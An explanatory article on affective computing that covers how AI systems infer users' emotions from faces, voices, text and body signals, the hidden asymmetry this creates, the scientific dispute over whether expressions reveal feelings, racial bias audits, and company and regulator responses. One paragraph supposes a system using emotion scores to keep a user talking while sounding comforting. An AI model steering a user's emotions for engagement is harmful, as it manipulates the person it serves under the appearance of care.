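# Emotional asymmetry between AI systems and their users

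## How machines read emotion, and what their users cannot see

Affective computing builds machines that detect, respond to or display emotion. Its products estimate how people feel from their faces, voices, words and bodily signals, and companies now sell them for cars, shops, schools, hospitals and customer service. General-purpose chatbots have begun to do the same. The people they assess learn very little in return. Emotional asymmetry is this imbalance, in which a system draws conclusions about a user's emotions but the user cannot read the system. Some critics think the machines cannot really read emotion, some researchers think they read it well enough to help, and others think accurate reading would be the greater danger.

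### From microphone to reply

For example, a woman might come home after her manager has dropped her from a project and tell a voice assistant, slowly and in a flat voice, that she is fine and it was just a long day. Her voice conveys some emotion that is almost absent from her words.

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, and what happens next depends on the product. Hume AI's documentation, *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, describes one commercial design. Software transcribes each sentence and attaches scores for the vocal expression. A speech-language model, which handles sound as well as text, then composes a reply and chooses a tone of voice to suit it, such as sympathy for sadness or an apologetic tone for frustration. The user hears the reply, while the transcript and scores go to the application of the developer using the service.

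*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant built at Columbia University. The assistant first converts speech into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, at 12.5 tokens per second, so a four-second sentence becomes about fifty tokens. A language model processes these and generates new ones, which a decoder turns into speech. None of these steps produces an emotion label. Whatever the model extracts from a user's flat delivery stays in the network's internal activity, and the user can observe its effect only in the reply.

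The same assistant can also receive an emotion label from a separate classifier. If a camera is on, the classifier estimates the user's expression, and the system writes the result as two numbers into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with the conversation and that users normally never see. One number is valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and the other is arousal, how activated or calm the person is. Both run from −1 to 1, and when they change, the reply to the same words can change too.

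The assistant's kind replies come from its training data. Dindar and colleagues had a language model write roughly 12,000 pairs of emotional remarks and supportive answers, with reassurance for sad speakers and validation for angry ones, and used a speech generator to voice them. They made another 6,000 pairs by giving each of 500 neutral remarks twelve answers, one per emotion, so that the assistant had to rely on the two numbers. They also withheld the numbers from a random third of the emotional examples, which taught the assistant to work from the voice alone when no camera or sensor data is available.

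### The four channels

Efforts to read emotion by machine began with the face, largely because the psychologist Paul Ekman had already supplied a code for it. He argued that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions, each with its own facial pattern, and later developed the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) attributes the theory's popularity among engineers partly to a worry that people conceal what they feel, a problem that a universal facial code seemed to offer a way around. AI researchers mostly ignored emotion until the 1990s, when Rosalind Picard at MIT named the field affective computing. Her definition, quoted in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing* (Tuschling and Weber-Guskar), covers "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", so the field's scope included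 influencing people's emotions from the start, as well as reading them.

A face pipeline begins by finding the face in the camera image. A landmark detector then places points on it, at the corners of the mouth, along the brows and around the eyes. Common schemes use 68 points or a mesh of 468. Another model estimates which action units are active. An action unit is one movement in Ekman's code, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips, and software can grade its strength from 0 to 5. Finally, a classifier assigns the expression to a category, typically neutral, anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise.

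Many current classifiers skip the middle steps and learn directly from pixels which patterns go with which category. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *OpenAHBU* that people cannot interpret the cues such networks learn. Their free toolkit runs eleven kinds of analysis on images or video of a face. It estimates valence and arousal, pain, the severity of depression and personality traits, as well as landmarks, action units and expressions. It can also analyze live camera video and store the results in a database. An earlier free toolkit, *OpenFace 3.0* (2025), processes webcam video in real time and requires no expertise in computer vision.

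The voice channel measures how the person speaks and ignores the words. Older methods compute quantities that an engineer chose beforehand, such as pitch, loudness, tempo and how much each varies. Newer methods pass the recording through a large neural network and feed its output, a list of numbers called an embedding, to the classifier. Koch, Harari and colleagues extracted both kinds of measure from short smartphone recordings in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*. In the woman's case, the measures would probably include a slow tempo, low volume and a narrow range of pitch, which fit sadness but also fit tiredness, boredom or speaking quietly to avoid waking a child in the next room.

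Early methods for reading emotion in text counted emotional words, and a simple count would have classed "fine" as positive. A language model processes each word in the context of the others and can also draw on the situation they describe. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) tested this by asking models and people to reason about what someone in a written scenario would feel. Their answers broadly agreed, and the models improved when they worked through intermediate steps before answering. If the woman mentions the project, then, a model has enough information to infer humiliation or worry about her job without hearing her voice. Covering her camera would not prevent this, because she has to use words to talk to a chatbot.

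Measuring body signals requires a sensor on or near the skin. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, from which software calculates heart rate and its variation. A skin conductance sensor passes a tiny current between two points and detects the change when the person sweats. The software divides the recording into short windows, and a network learns which patterns go with which labels. Skin conductance tracks arousal much better than valence, because it rises with both fright and delight. Dindar and colleagues gave their assistant estimates based on recordings of heart activity, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, all taken from existing research datasets. Heart rate is the easiest of these to collect in ordinary life, because many watches already record it.

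### Categories, dimensions and what the numbers mean

Some systems sort emotions into categories, and others measure them along dimensions. A category system assigns a probability to each emotion on a list. For the woman's face, it might output 0.6 for sad, 0.3 for tired and 0.1 for neutral. A dimension system places her at a point on a plane whose axes are valence and arousal. Categories are easier to act on ("if angry, transfer the call"), but dimensions handle mild and mixed states better.

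Dindar and colleagues convert the first kind of output into the second. They give each of twelve named emotions a fixed anchor point on the plane and then take a weighted average:

ẑ = Σₖ p(yₖ | x) · μ(yₖ)

Here p(yₖ | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to emotion yₖ given the signal x, and μ(yₖ) is that emotion's anchor point. Suppose sad lies at (−0.8, −0.4), tired at (−0.3, −0.8) and neutral at (0, 0). The woman's valence is then 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.57, and her arousal is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.48. The assistant receives a reading of "fairly unpleasant, low energy" and can answer softly.

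This average can hide a classifier's uncertainty, although the Columbia group likes it for preserving uncertainty and not forcing a mixed state into a single word. Suppose a classifier gives a loud, fast speaker a one-half probability of being excited and a one-half probability of being furious. With anchors at (0.7, 0.8) and (−0.7, 0.8), the average is (0, 0.8), which describes someone highly activated and neither pleased nor displeased. The classifier gave no support to that state, and the two numbers the assistant receives no longer reflect the uncertainty that ought to make it careful.

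Commercial systems often score many expressions at once, and the scores need not add up to one. Hume AI's *Speech prosody*, which documents software that the company closed in June 2026, includes sample output for the spoken sentence "I'm so happy to see you". The full output scores 48 expressions, including joy at 0.482 and admiration at 0.107. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, the company's current service uses 415 names for vocal expressions and another 190 for qualities of the voice such as "monotone", and it can return results live from a microphone. A longer list of names does not by itself make the measurement more accurate, because accuracy depends on what the scores stand for.

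### Felt, shown and inferred emotion

An emotion classifier learns from labeled examples. The labels most often come from observers, who look at a face or listen to a clip and choose a word or a number to describe the emotion. Developers train and score the system against these labels, which are called the ground truth. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar describe a shift of much of this labeling from the laboratory to online crowd-work services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where it costs less.

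Raters disagree, so developers average their ratings. *Evaluating Evaluators*, an older paper on emotional speech, found that classifiers performed better with averaged ratings than with those of single individuals. But averaging keeps what most strangers agree on and discards the judgment of the occasional rater who noticed something else. The woman's sister might know exactly what that flat voice means, but nobody that close to the speaker took part in the labelling.

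Other kinds of ground truth are further from experience, or closer to it. Prégent points out that many of the face images in early training sets show people who were told to pretend to feel an emotion. In the training speech for Sympatheia, the emotion was part of an instruction to a language model, so there was no human speaker to feel it. Datasets of self-reports, in which people write about their own emotional experiences, are closer to experience, but they are limited because people forget, simplify and sometimes do not know what they felt.

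The word "emotion" covers three different things in this field, and mixing them up causes much confusion. Felt emotion is what the person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Shown emotion is what observers see or hear in the person's face, voice, words or posture. Inferred emotion is the label or score that a system assigns. Suppose the woman feels humiliated and frightened for her job but shows tiredness. The system infers tiredness, and this counts as correct against its ground truth because a panel of observers would have given the same answer.

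At least one company, Hume AI, has been frank about this. Its *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for the older service, explained that a score reflected how likely an average human perceiver would be to use that emotion word for the expression, and that the outputs were "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". Its *Use case guidelines* tell developers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between experience and expression. Psychologists dispute how much expressions reveal about felt emotion, above all in the face. The research base is large but does not easily settle the matter, since, as Koch and colleagues note, most of the evidence linking speech and emotion concerns emotions that people expressed, acted out or had labelled by others. A developer who reads the company's warnings knows what a score of 0.482 for joy leaves out, but the person whose speech was scored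 has usually not read them.

### General models take over

For most of the field's history, machines needed specialised software to read emotion. Foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, now appear to pick up affective abilities during general training, a shift that Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues call a disruption in *Affective computing has changed* (2026). The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems using large language models now compete with specialised ones when suitably prompted or adapted.

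ChatGPT's voice feature shows the change within a single product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the feature's first version chained three models: one transcribed the speech, one wrote an answer and one read it aloud. Two OpenAI engineers, Uberti and Malkani (2026), write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that such chains ignored cues like tone and pacing. The woman's flat voice would have been lost at the first step, leaving only the words "I'm fine". GPT-4o followed in 2024 and processed text, images and sound in the same neural network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Prégent recalls that at the launch event a researcher showed GPT-4o his face and asked about his emotions, and it answered that he looked happy and cheerful, with perhaps a touch of excitement. GPT-4o was a chatbot that could also read emotions, and OpenAI did not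 present it as an emotion recognition product.

The current version, GPT-Live, dates from July 2026 and processes incoming speech continuously while it talks. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, though those who only dictate get a transcript rather than a spoken exchange. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists "affective dialog" as a standard feature, meaning that the model adapts its style and tone to the expression in the user's input. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reports that in January 2026 Google DeepMind also moved to hire Hume AI's chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers to build voice and emotion technology into Google's main models.

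*Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports tests in which some speech-to-speech systems received sound but still relied on the words and overlooked hesitation, emphasis and volume, while others recognised emotion very well. Users have no practical way to tell which kind of system they are talking to. They can no longer judge by whether the company has installed a product with "emotion" in its name.

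The move to general models also changes how a system stores its conclusions about emotion. A system with separate parts writes its mood estimate as a line in a file, which an engineer can read and the company could show to the user. A single network that takes in sound and produces sound may never write such a line. *PRISM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes end-to-end speech models for lacking interpretable control over emotion, and *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the opacity of emotional interpretation among the field's open problems. The user model, or whatever a system represents about the person it is talking to, can therefore be obscure to the company as well as to the user.

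### What the user cannot see

Suppose the woman had video-called a friend instead. The friend might mistake her flat voice for annoyance, but the woman could see the friend's face stiffen, guess what had happened and correct the mistake. Each gives off signals while reading the other's, either can be wrong, and each knows roughly what the other wants from the call. Human conversations can be lopsided too. A therapist learns far more about a client than the client learns about the therapist, and a salesperson has reasons to hide a motive. But the client knows what a therapist is for, the customer knows the salesperson is selling, and both can watch the other person's face.

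She cannot see the assistant's own state, if it has one. Her friend's softened voice is some evidence that the friend is moved, but the assistant's is evidence that the system has estimated her mood as low and that its training pairs low moods with soft replies. She can infer nothing certain from it about the system's own state. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar observe that affective computing has not so far aimed to build machines with conscious feelings. *Feeling Machines* (2025), a position paper by Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, goes further and holds that these systems do not experience emotions in the human sense and that users' trust rests on what they project onto humanlike behaviour. Any better evidence about a model's internal states has to come from people who can examine the network, which she cannot do.

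She also cannot see the system's conclusions about her. Hume AI's voice product sends its scores to the developer's application, which may display or withhold them. OpenAI runs related checks for safety. According to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation, and it can steer the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. This may help a user in distress, but she receives the intervention without the assessment that triggered it. She could ask the assistant how she sounds, but its answer would be generated like any other reply, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever shaped the earlier ones.

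The purpose of the measurement is the hardest thing for a user to work out from the conversation. For its older service, Hume AI advised developers to give the scores to a language model as a plain sentence about the user's mood, use them to predict customer satisfaction, and track how often users laugh or sigh in frustration during product tests. It also suggested using them to train an AI tutor to improve students' performance and well-being. A company that simply wanted longer sessions could use the same scores. A system designed to comfort a user and a system designed to keep her talking could both say "that sounds like a hard day, do you want to talk about it?" in the same gentle voice.

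All of this can happen even when the reading is wrong. She can clear things up in one sentence if her friend mistakes tiredness for anger. But when the assistant's classifier makes the same mistake, the wrong number can stay in the system prompt and affect every later reply, and she cannot correct it because she does not know it exists.

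## The view that expressions do not reveal emotions

Sceptics think a face on its own does not contain enough information to settle what a person feels, so more photographs and larger networks cannot stop a classifier from mistaking a tired woman for an angry one. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), makes this case most fully. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, wrote it with four co-authors from psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

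Barrett and colleagues argue against what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial configuration, from which an observer can tell the emotion. Charles Darwin proposed these configurations, now familiar from emoji and nursery posters, in 1872. He was inspired by an anatomist's drawings and a neurologist's photographs, and Barrett and colleagues stress that he stipulated the configurations rather than discovered them. Few scientists hold the common view in its simplest form. Proponents of the basic emotion approach, associated mainly with Paul Ekman, allow for variation around each typical face, which they attribute to politeness, self-control or local custom. But they still treat the typical face as good evidence of the emotion.

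### What a scowl is worth

Inferring anger from a scowl is a reverse inference, from an effect back to its cause. The inference depends on P(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. Experiments usually measure P(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls, which can be very different.

Suppose a camera records an office worker at 2,000 moments, and she is angry in 100 of them. She scowls in a quarter of her angry moments, which makes 25 scowls. She also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, which makes 95 more. A machine that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be right about only 25 of the 120 scowls, or about one in five. Even if she scowled every time she was angry, the machine would be right only about half the time.

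Barrett and colleagues therefore hold that an inference from face to feeling has to pass four tests: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity.

A scowl is a reliable expression of anger if angry people usually scowl. Most studies test only whether people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, which is a low bar. Barrett and colleagues adapted stricter thresholds from earlier work by the emotion researchers Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. A face that appears in 20 to 39% of cases counts as weak evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate, and 70% or more as strong. Their review draws on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the predicted face appeared in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. Barrett puts the figure for scowling in anger at about 25%. Angry people also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

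The pooled figures came from an early version of *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which reports three meta-analyses. The first covered studies that used Ekman's coding system to look for the complete predicted expression. On average, that expression occurred with the emotion at a rate of .13, or roughly one episode in eight. The second also included partial expressions and other coding methods, and the average rate rose to .23. The third compared the strength of the emotion people reported with the strength of the predicted expression, and the average correlation was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

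Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They note that the association is up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. They are right that the link is real and, by the standards of their field, large. But a correlation of .30 means that the strength of the expression accounts for only 9% of the variation in the strength of the reported feeling. A link of that size can matter a good deal to a theory of emotion, but it gives an employer very little information about what the person on the screen is feeling.

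A scowl is specific to anger if it rarely appears with other states. The review found few studies that report how often a face appears when the matching emotion is absent. The best-known counterexample to specificity is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy, though many take it as the mark of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way, and interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

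A finding is generalisable if it holds outside the laboratory and in other populations. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers have instead asked such people to pose expressions or interpret photographs. When Ekman filmed members of the Fore of Papua New Guinea posing emotions, American students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Some studies provide opposing evidence, including *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple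 cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Students in several countries pose similar faces when asked to show anger, fear or surprise, and these poses match the textbook expressions far better than the faces people make during actual emotional episodes do. Observers also agree well when they choose an emotion word from a short list to match a posed face. But with this method they agree even when both the emotions and the expressions are invented, so some of the agreement must come from the list. This matters for machines because many of the people who label training images also choose from a list.

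Validity is the hardest of the four criteria to meet. Even if scowls went with anger reliably, specifically and everywhere, a scientist would still need an independent way to know that the people in the study were angry. Bodily measures do not provide one, because blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger. Researchers fall back on what participants report, on what observers think, or on their own assumptions about what makes people angry. In one early experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and recorded the resulting scowls as anger. The same group later concluded that those faces showed distress in general. Barrett and colleagues conclude that what the field calls accuracy is usually agreement between judges.

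Not all researchers in the field share the review's view. The review cites a 2014 survey in which 119 of 149 emotion researchers saw compelling evidence that some emotions have universal facial or vocal signals, though the survey did not cover how much those signals vary. In an article published alongside the review, Keltner, Jessica Tracy and two colleagues agreed that faces do not match the six emotions one-to-one but argued that researchers should measure more of the body and voice.

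### What actors do with their faces

Studies that ask people to pose "anger" invite a stereotype, since one word gives them nothing else to work with. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) instead used photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors short scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The team excluded pictures with hidden or sharply tilted faces, which left 604 photographs of 155 actors.

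A group of 839 people read the scenes without the pictures and rated how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions. The team assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders then recorded which facial movements each photograph showed, and the team compared them with the face that the basic emotion approach predicts for that emotion, using a match score:

m = 2 × (movements the two faces share) / (total movements in both faces)

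A score of 1 means the faces make identical movements, and 0 means they share none. Suppose the predicted angry face has three movements (furrowed brows, wide eyes, tight lips) and an actor furrows his brows and opens his mouth. The faces share one movement, and their movement counts add up to five, so m = 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, which is just enough to count as moderate.

Most emotions had a median score below 0.4. The exceptions were fear and surprise at 0.44 each, happiness at 0.50, and awe at 0.63, though only two scenes were classed as awe. The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, close to the rate in studies of real anger, and about half of their scowls occurred in scenes with other emotional meanings. Stronger emotion did not make the faces clearer. Across the nine emotions for which the team could calculate false alarms, the average false alarm rate was 58% for all scenes and 77%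 for the most intense ones, perhaps because intense scenes tend to evoke several emotions at once.

The team also had an algorithm group the scenes by their whole pattern of ratings instead of by a single emotion word. It produced 80 groups, and in 34 of them the actors' faces were at least moderately alike. In only one of those 34 did the faces resemble the expression predicted for a single emotion, fear. Le Mau and colleagues take this to mean that facial expressions vary more closely with situations than with emotion words. That is plausible, though ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs.

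This is evidence about the emotions the actors showed, since nobody knows what they felt. Still photographs also lose the timing of a movement, and the coders' agreement with one another on the same measure was only 0.71, so even a perfect pose would probably have scored below 1. But the setting should have favoured the textbook faces, because actors want an audience to understand them and a clear pose works well in a still portrait.

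### A guess with decimal places

Software that detects facial movements makes errors. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, accuracy on everyday images fell below 83%, compared with more than 90% on well-lit laboratory poses. But the sceptics' argument would apply even to a perfect detector. Shown the office worker, such a detector might report that she has lowered her brows with a strength of 4 out of 5, a measurement that another instrument could check. If its next line of output is "angry: 0.83", that result rests on an assumption about what lowered brows mean in her case, and the camera provides no information about that. Barrett and colleagues write of technology companies that "their technology detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

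Both lines look alike on a dashboard. A manager may take a score of 0.83 seriously but would dismiss a colleague's remark that "she looked cross to me".

Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, extend this complaint beyond the face. They describe facial movements, heart rate, tone of voice and emoji as proxy data, which stand in for something nobody has measured directly. How useful a proxy is depends on what an emotion is, which theorists dispute. Some treat emotions as drives that prepare the body to act, which makes bodily signs central evidence. Others treat them as judgments about a situation or as felt experiences, in which case heart rate may reveal very little. Alan Fridlund, an ethologist, holds that expressions are social displays that provide no evidence about inner states.

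An engineer who chooses a sensor therefore takes a side in this dispute, often without noticing. Stark and Hoey think industry came to favor Ekman's theory largely because its short list of universal expressions is easy to compute with. They warn against treating the resulting labels as ground truth about human emotion.

An uncertain guess about someone's emotions can still be useful. A system that reported a one-in-five chance that a person is angry, and had good evidence for that number, would not be wrong. The sceptics' objection is strongest when a product hides its uncertainty or when someone's job or treatment depends on the answer.

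### Errors that fall unequally

Some errors are worse for particular groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The photographs were 400 players' official portraits, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. Rhue reports in *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, an article for The Conversation, that on average Face++ scored black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

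Face++ rated black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players who smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service showed a racial gap when expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as smiles widened. Both results come from 2018 software and portraits of male athletes, so they cannot show how current products behave.

A more recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) took two research models, each trained on a widely used collection of face images, and ran them on a separate set of faces that observers had labelled by race. They then counted how many of the people whom the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were smiling. The share was 23.4% for people labelled white, 33% for those labelled black, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian.

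These findings do not depend on the sceptics' theory. If a smile is weak evidence of happiness, a smiling player may have been angry. But software that scores the same smile differently on a black face and a white one is defective whatever smiles mean. Better agreement with observers would not necessarily correct this, because the observers who supply the labels may share the bias.

Khan and Stinson also checked whether the training images showed spontaneous expressions, as collections gathered "in the wild" are supposed to. They judged 40.9% of a sample of 761 to be posed. Their signs of posing included a recognisable film actor, a plain studio background, and a smile without raised cheeks. The last sign is unreliable because people can raise their cheeks at will, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The film stills and stock photographs are stronger evidence of posing, and they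 suggest that models learn partly from the stereotyped poses that Barrett and colleagues warn about.

### What companies and regulators did

HireVue, an American company whose software assesses recorded job interviews, is the case people cite most often as a victory for the sceptics. It announced in January 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces, but it did not give the science of emotion as a reason. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company had stopped in March 2020, after internal research found that language analysis had improved so much that the video added little. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also cited public concern, telling WIRED in *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that the feature added some value but "wasn't worth the concern".

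Some of that concern came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue continued to analyse applicants' speech, and its chief data scientist said that pauses and tone still played a small part in the assessment.

Microsoft's withdrawal owed more to the scientific argument. The company had advertised that the emotions its service detected were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", a claim Barrett and colleagues quoted in 2019 as an example of the common view. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature from its face service, citing privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the inability to generalise the link between expression and emotional state across uses, regions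 and populations. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing ones until June 30, 2023. Microsoft kept the capability for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities.

In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a warning, *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people*. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that emotion AI products "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the office had yet to see one that satisfied data protection requirements. Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for ‘emotional analysis’* reports that the office also called the technology "pseudo-scientific". The office said it would investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly, but it banned nothing. The warning also covered gaze, gait, heartbeat and skin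 moisture, so the studies of faces cannot support all of it by themselves. The European Union later cited similar scientific doubts in the recitals of its AI Act.

### Where the argument is weaker

The evidence is strongest against a system that sees only a face and must pick one emotion from a fixed list. A machine with other information may do better, and the actors study gives a reason to think so. Le Mau and colleagues had a second sample of people rate the photographs, some with the scene described and some without. Ratings of face and scene together were closer to ratings of the scene alone (median correlation .84) than to ratings of the face alone (.66). These are observers' opinions and not reports of anyone's feelings, but they suggest that a chatbot whose user has just described being dropped from a project has better evidence of her emotions than a camera pointed at her.

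A system that claims to estimate only pleasantness and arousal is claiming less than one that names specific emotions, which helps somewhat. Barrett and colleagues think that young infants probably perceive these two dimensions in faces, rather than specific emotions. But at very intense moments, faces may not even show whether someone feels pleasure or displeasure, according to research that Le Mau and colleagues cite. Adding a heart monitor doesn't easily solve the problem either, because the pooled studies of bodily changes show no fixed signature for anger or any other emotion.

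A system might judge emotions more accurately if it observed one person for a long time. In the office example, most of the error came from scowls that had nothing to do with anger. A system that had watched the same worker for a year might learn that she scowls at spreadsheets and goes quiet when she is angry, and it could then discount the scowls and attend to the silence. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that individuals have their own bodily patterns for each emotion, and note that nobody has properly tested it. They want scientists to follow people through many situations with video, heart monitors and eye tracking, record who else is present, and ask participants to describe what they felt. Without those descriptions, even a year of recordings would not solve the validity problem. A company that wanted to answer the sceptics' objections this way would have to collect far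 more data about its users than photographs of their faces.

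## The view that machines can read emotion well enough to help

Rosalind Picard worries more about people's distress going unnoticed than about machines reporting emotions nobody has, which is the sceptics' concern. In *Creating Intelligent Computing*, an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive, she recalls a woman telling her that she was under enormous stress and that everyone around her was missing it. Picard came to think that people misread autistic people's stress all the time. Her laboratory had already built sensors that could measure some of that stress, though they still had a lot of wires.

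Rosalind Picard has argued for machines that can read emotion since the 1990s. MIT Media Lab's *When AI Recognizes Emotion, with Rosalind Picard* quotes her 1997 book, in which she wrote that "genuinely intelligent" computers would need to recognise and express emotions. They would not have to feel any. In Church Times' *Rosalind Picard, academic, inventor* (2023), she says that computers have no feelings or conscious experience like people's, but that programmers can still make them behave with more emotional intelligence.

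When the woman who lost her project tells her assistant that she is fine, an assistant that processes only her words may move on to tomorrow's shopping. On Picard's view, that is a failure too, and an imperfect reading should be judged by whether it serves her better than no reading at all. Picard and Alan Cowen, the psychologist who founded Hume AI, have both started companies based on this view, so they have had a financial interest in its being right.

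### Weak clues that add up

Cowen argues in *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* that a smile can carry information about emotion even if it does not always go with the same state, just as a word can be informative despite having several meanings. "Fine," for example, may mean content, resigned or furious. Someone who hears a scream from the living room is right to react differently than to a laugh, even without being sure what either one means.

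In the earlier example of the office worker, a scowl was five times as likely when she was angry, and it raised the probability of anger from 5% to about 21%. That alone is a poor basis for calling her angry, but a system can go on to combine the scowl with other clues:

odds after = odds before × (ratio for clue 1) × (ratio for clue 2) × …

Her odds of being angry start at 1 to 19. Suppose a clipped voice and a message reading "do whatever you think is best" are, like the scowl, each five times as likely when she is angry as when she is not. The scowl moves the odds to 5 to 19, the voice to 25 to 19, and the message to 125 to 19, a probability of about 87%.

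This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether she is angry. But a difficult spreadsheet could cause both the scowl and the clipped voice, and a system that counted them as separate evidence would overestimate the probability that she is angry. To estimate the ratios, a researcher also has to know when she was really angry, which brings back the validity problem that Barrett and colleagues raised.

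### Six million videos

Cowen thinks the field argued for so long because its datasets were too small to settle the question. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a much larger study, published in *Nature* by a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley. The team analysed six million public videos from 144 countries to find out whether people make similar faces in similar situations.

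The researchers first needed software that could label facial expressions. Raters watched clips with one face highlighted and marked which of 28 expressions they saw. The team gave them no training, examples or definitions because it wanted an ordinary viewer's impression. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the raters were English speakers in India, who made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each lasting one to three seconds. A neural network learned to predict their labels from the moving face. The team then concentrated on the 16 expressions the network predicted best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

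A second network labelled the situation, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, using the picture, title and description. The team ran both networks on three million videos shot on mobile phones and correlated the expressions with 653 contexts. "Awe" faces occurred more often in videos with fireworks, "amusement" faces with practical jokes, and "triumph" faces with sport. The team calculated these correlations separately for 12 world regions. The regions shared about 70% of the associations, and neighbouring regions generally had more similar patterns than distant ones.

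The context network might have been using the faces in the picture, which would make the result partly circular. So the team labelled the contexts of another three million videos from their titles and descriptions alone. The pattern held, though slightly weaker.

The 70% figure compares regions with one another. It does not mean that a viewer could tell the situation from the face 70% of the time. If awe were only weakly associated with fireworks, but to the same degree in every region, the regions would still agree closely.

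Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, called the use of video and context a step forward. But she told Scientific American that all the raters came from one culture and chose from a list of emotion words, such as "anger", instead of describing what they saw, such as a scowl. The network may therefore have learned the raters' beliefs about faces. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh who reviewed the paper for the journal, added that the expressions do not reveal emotion or intention.

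The raters could also see the scene around the face, and someone who notices a stadium may choose "triumph" partly because of it. The network was given only the face, which reduces this problem, but it could still pick up incidental cues. Cowen reports that it labelled anyone in sunglasses as proud, and that the team discarded many of its outputs as a result. Repeating the study with titles and descriptions prevents faces from influencing the context labels, but the scene could still have influenced how raters labelled expressions.

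Cowen agreed with the objection about feelings. "We don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements", he told Scientific American, adding that the team did not claim to infer it. The same face at a sporting event might go with a more pleasant experience in one culture than in another. The study is therefore about the emotions people show and the situations in which they show them.

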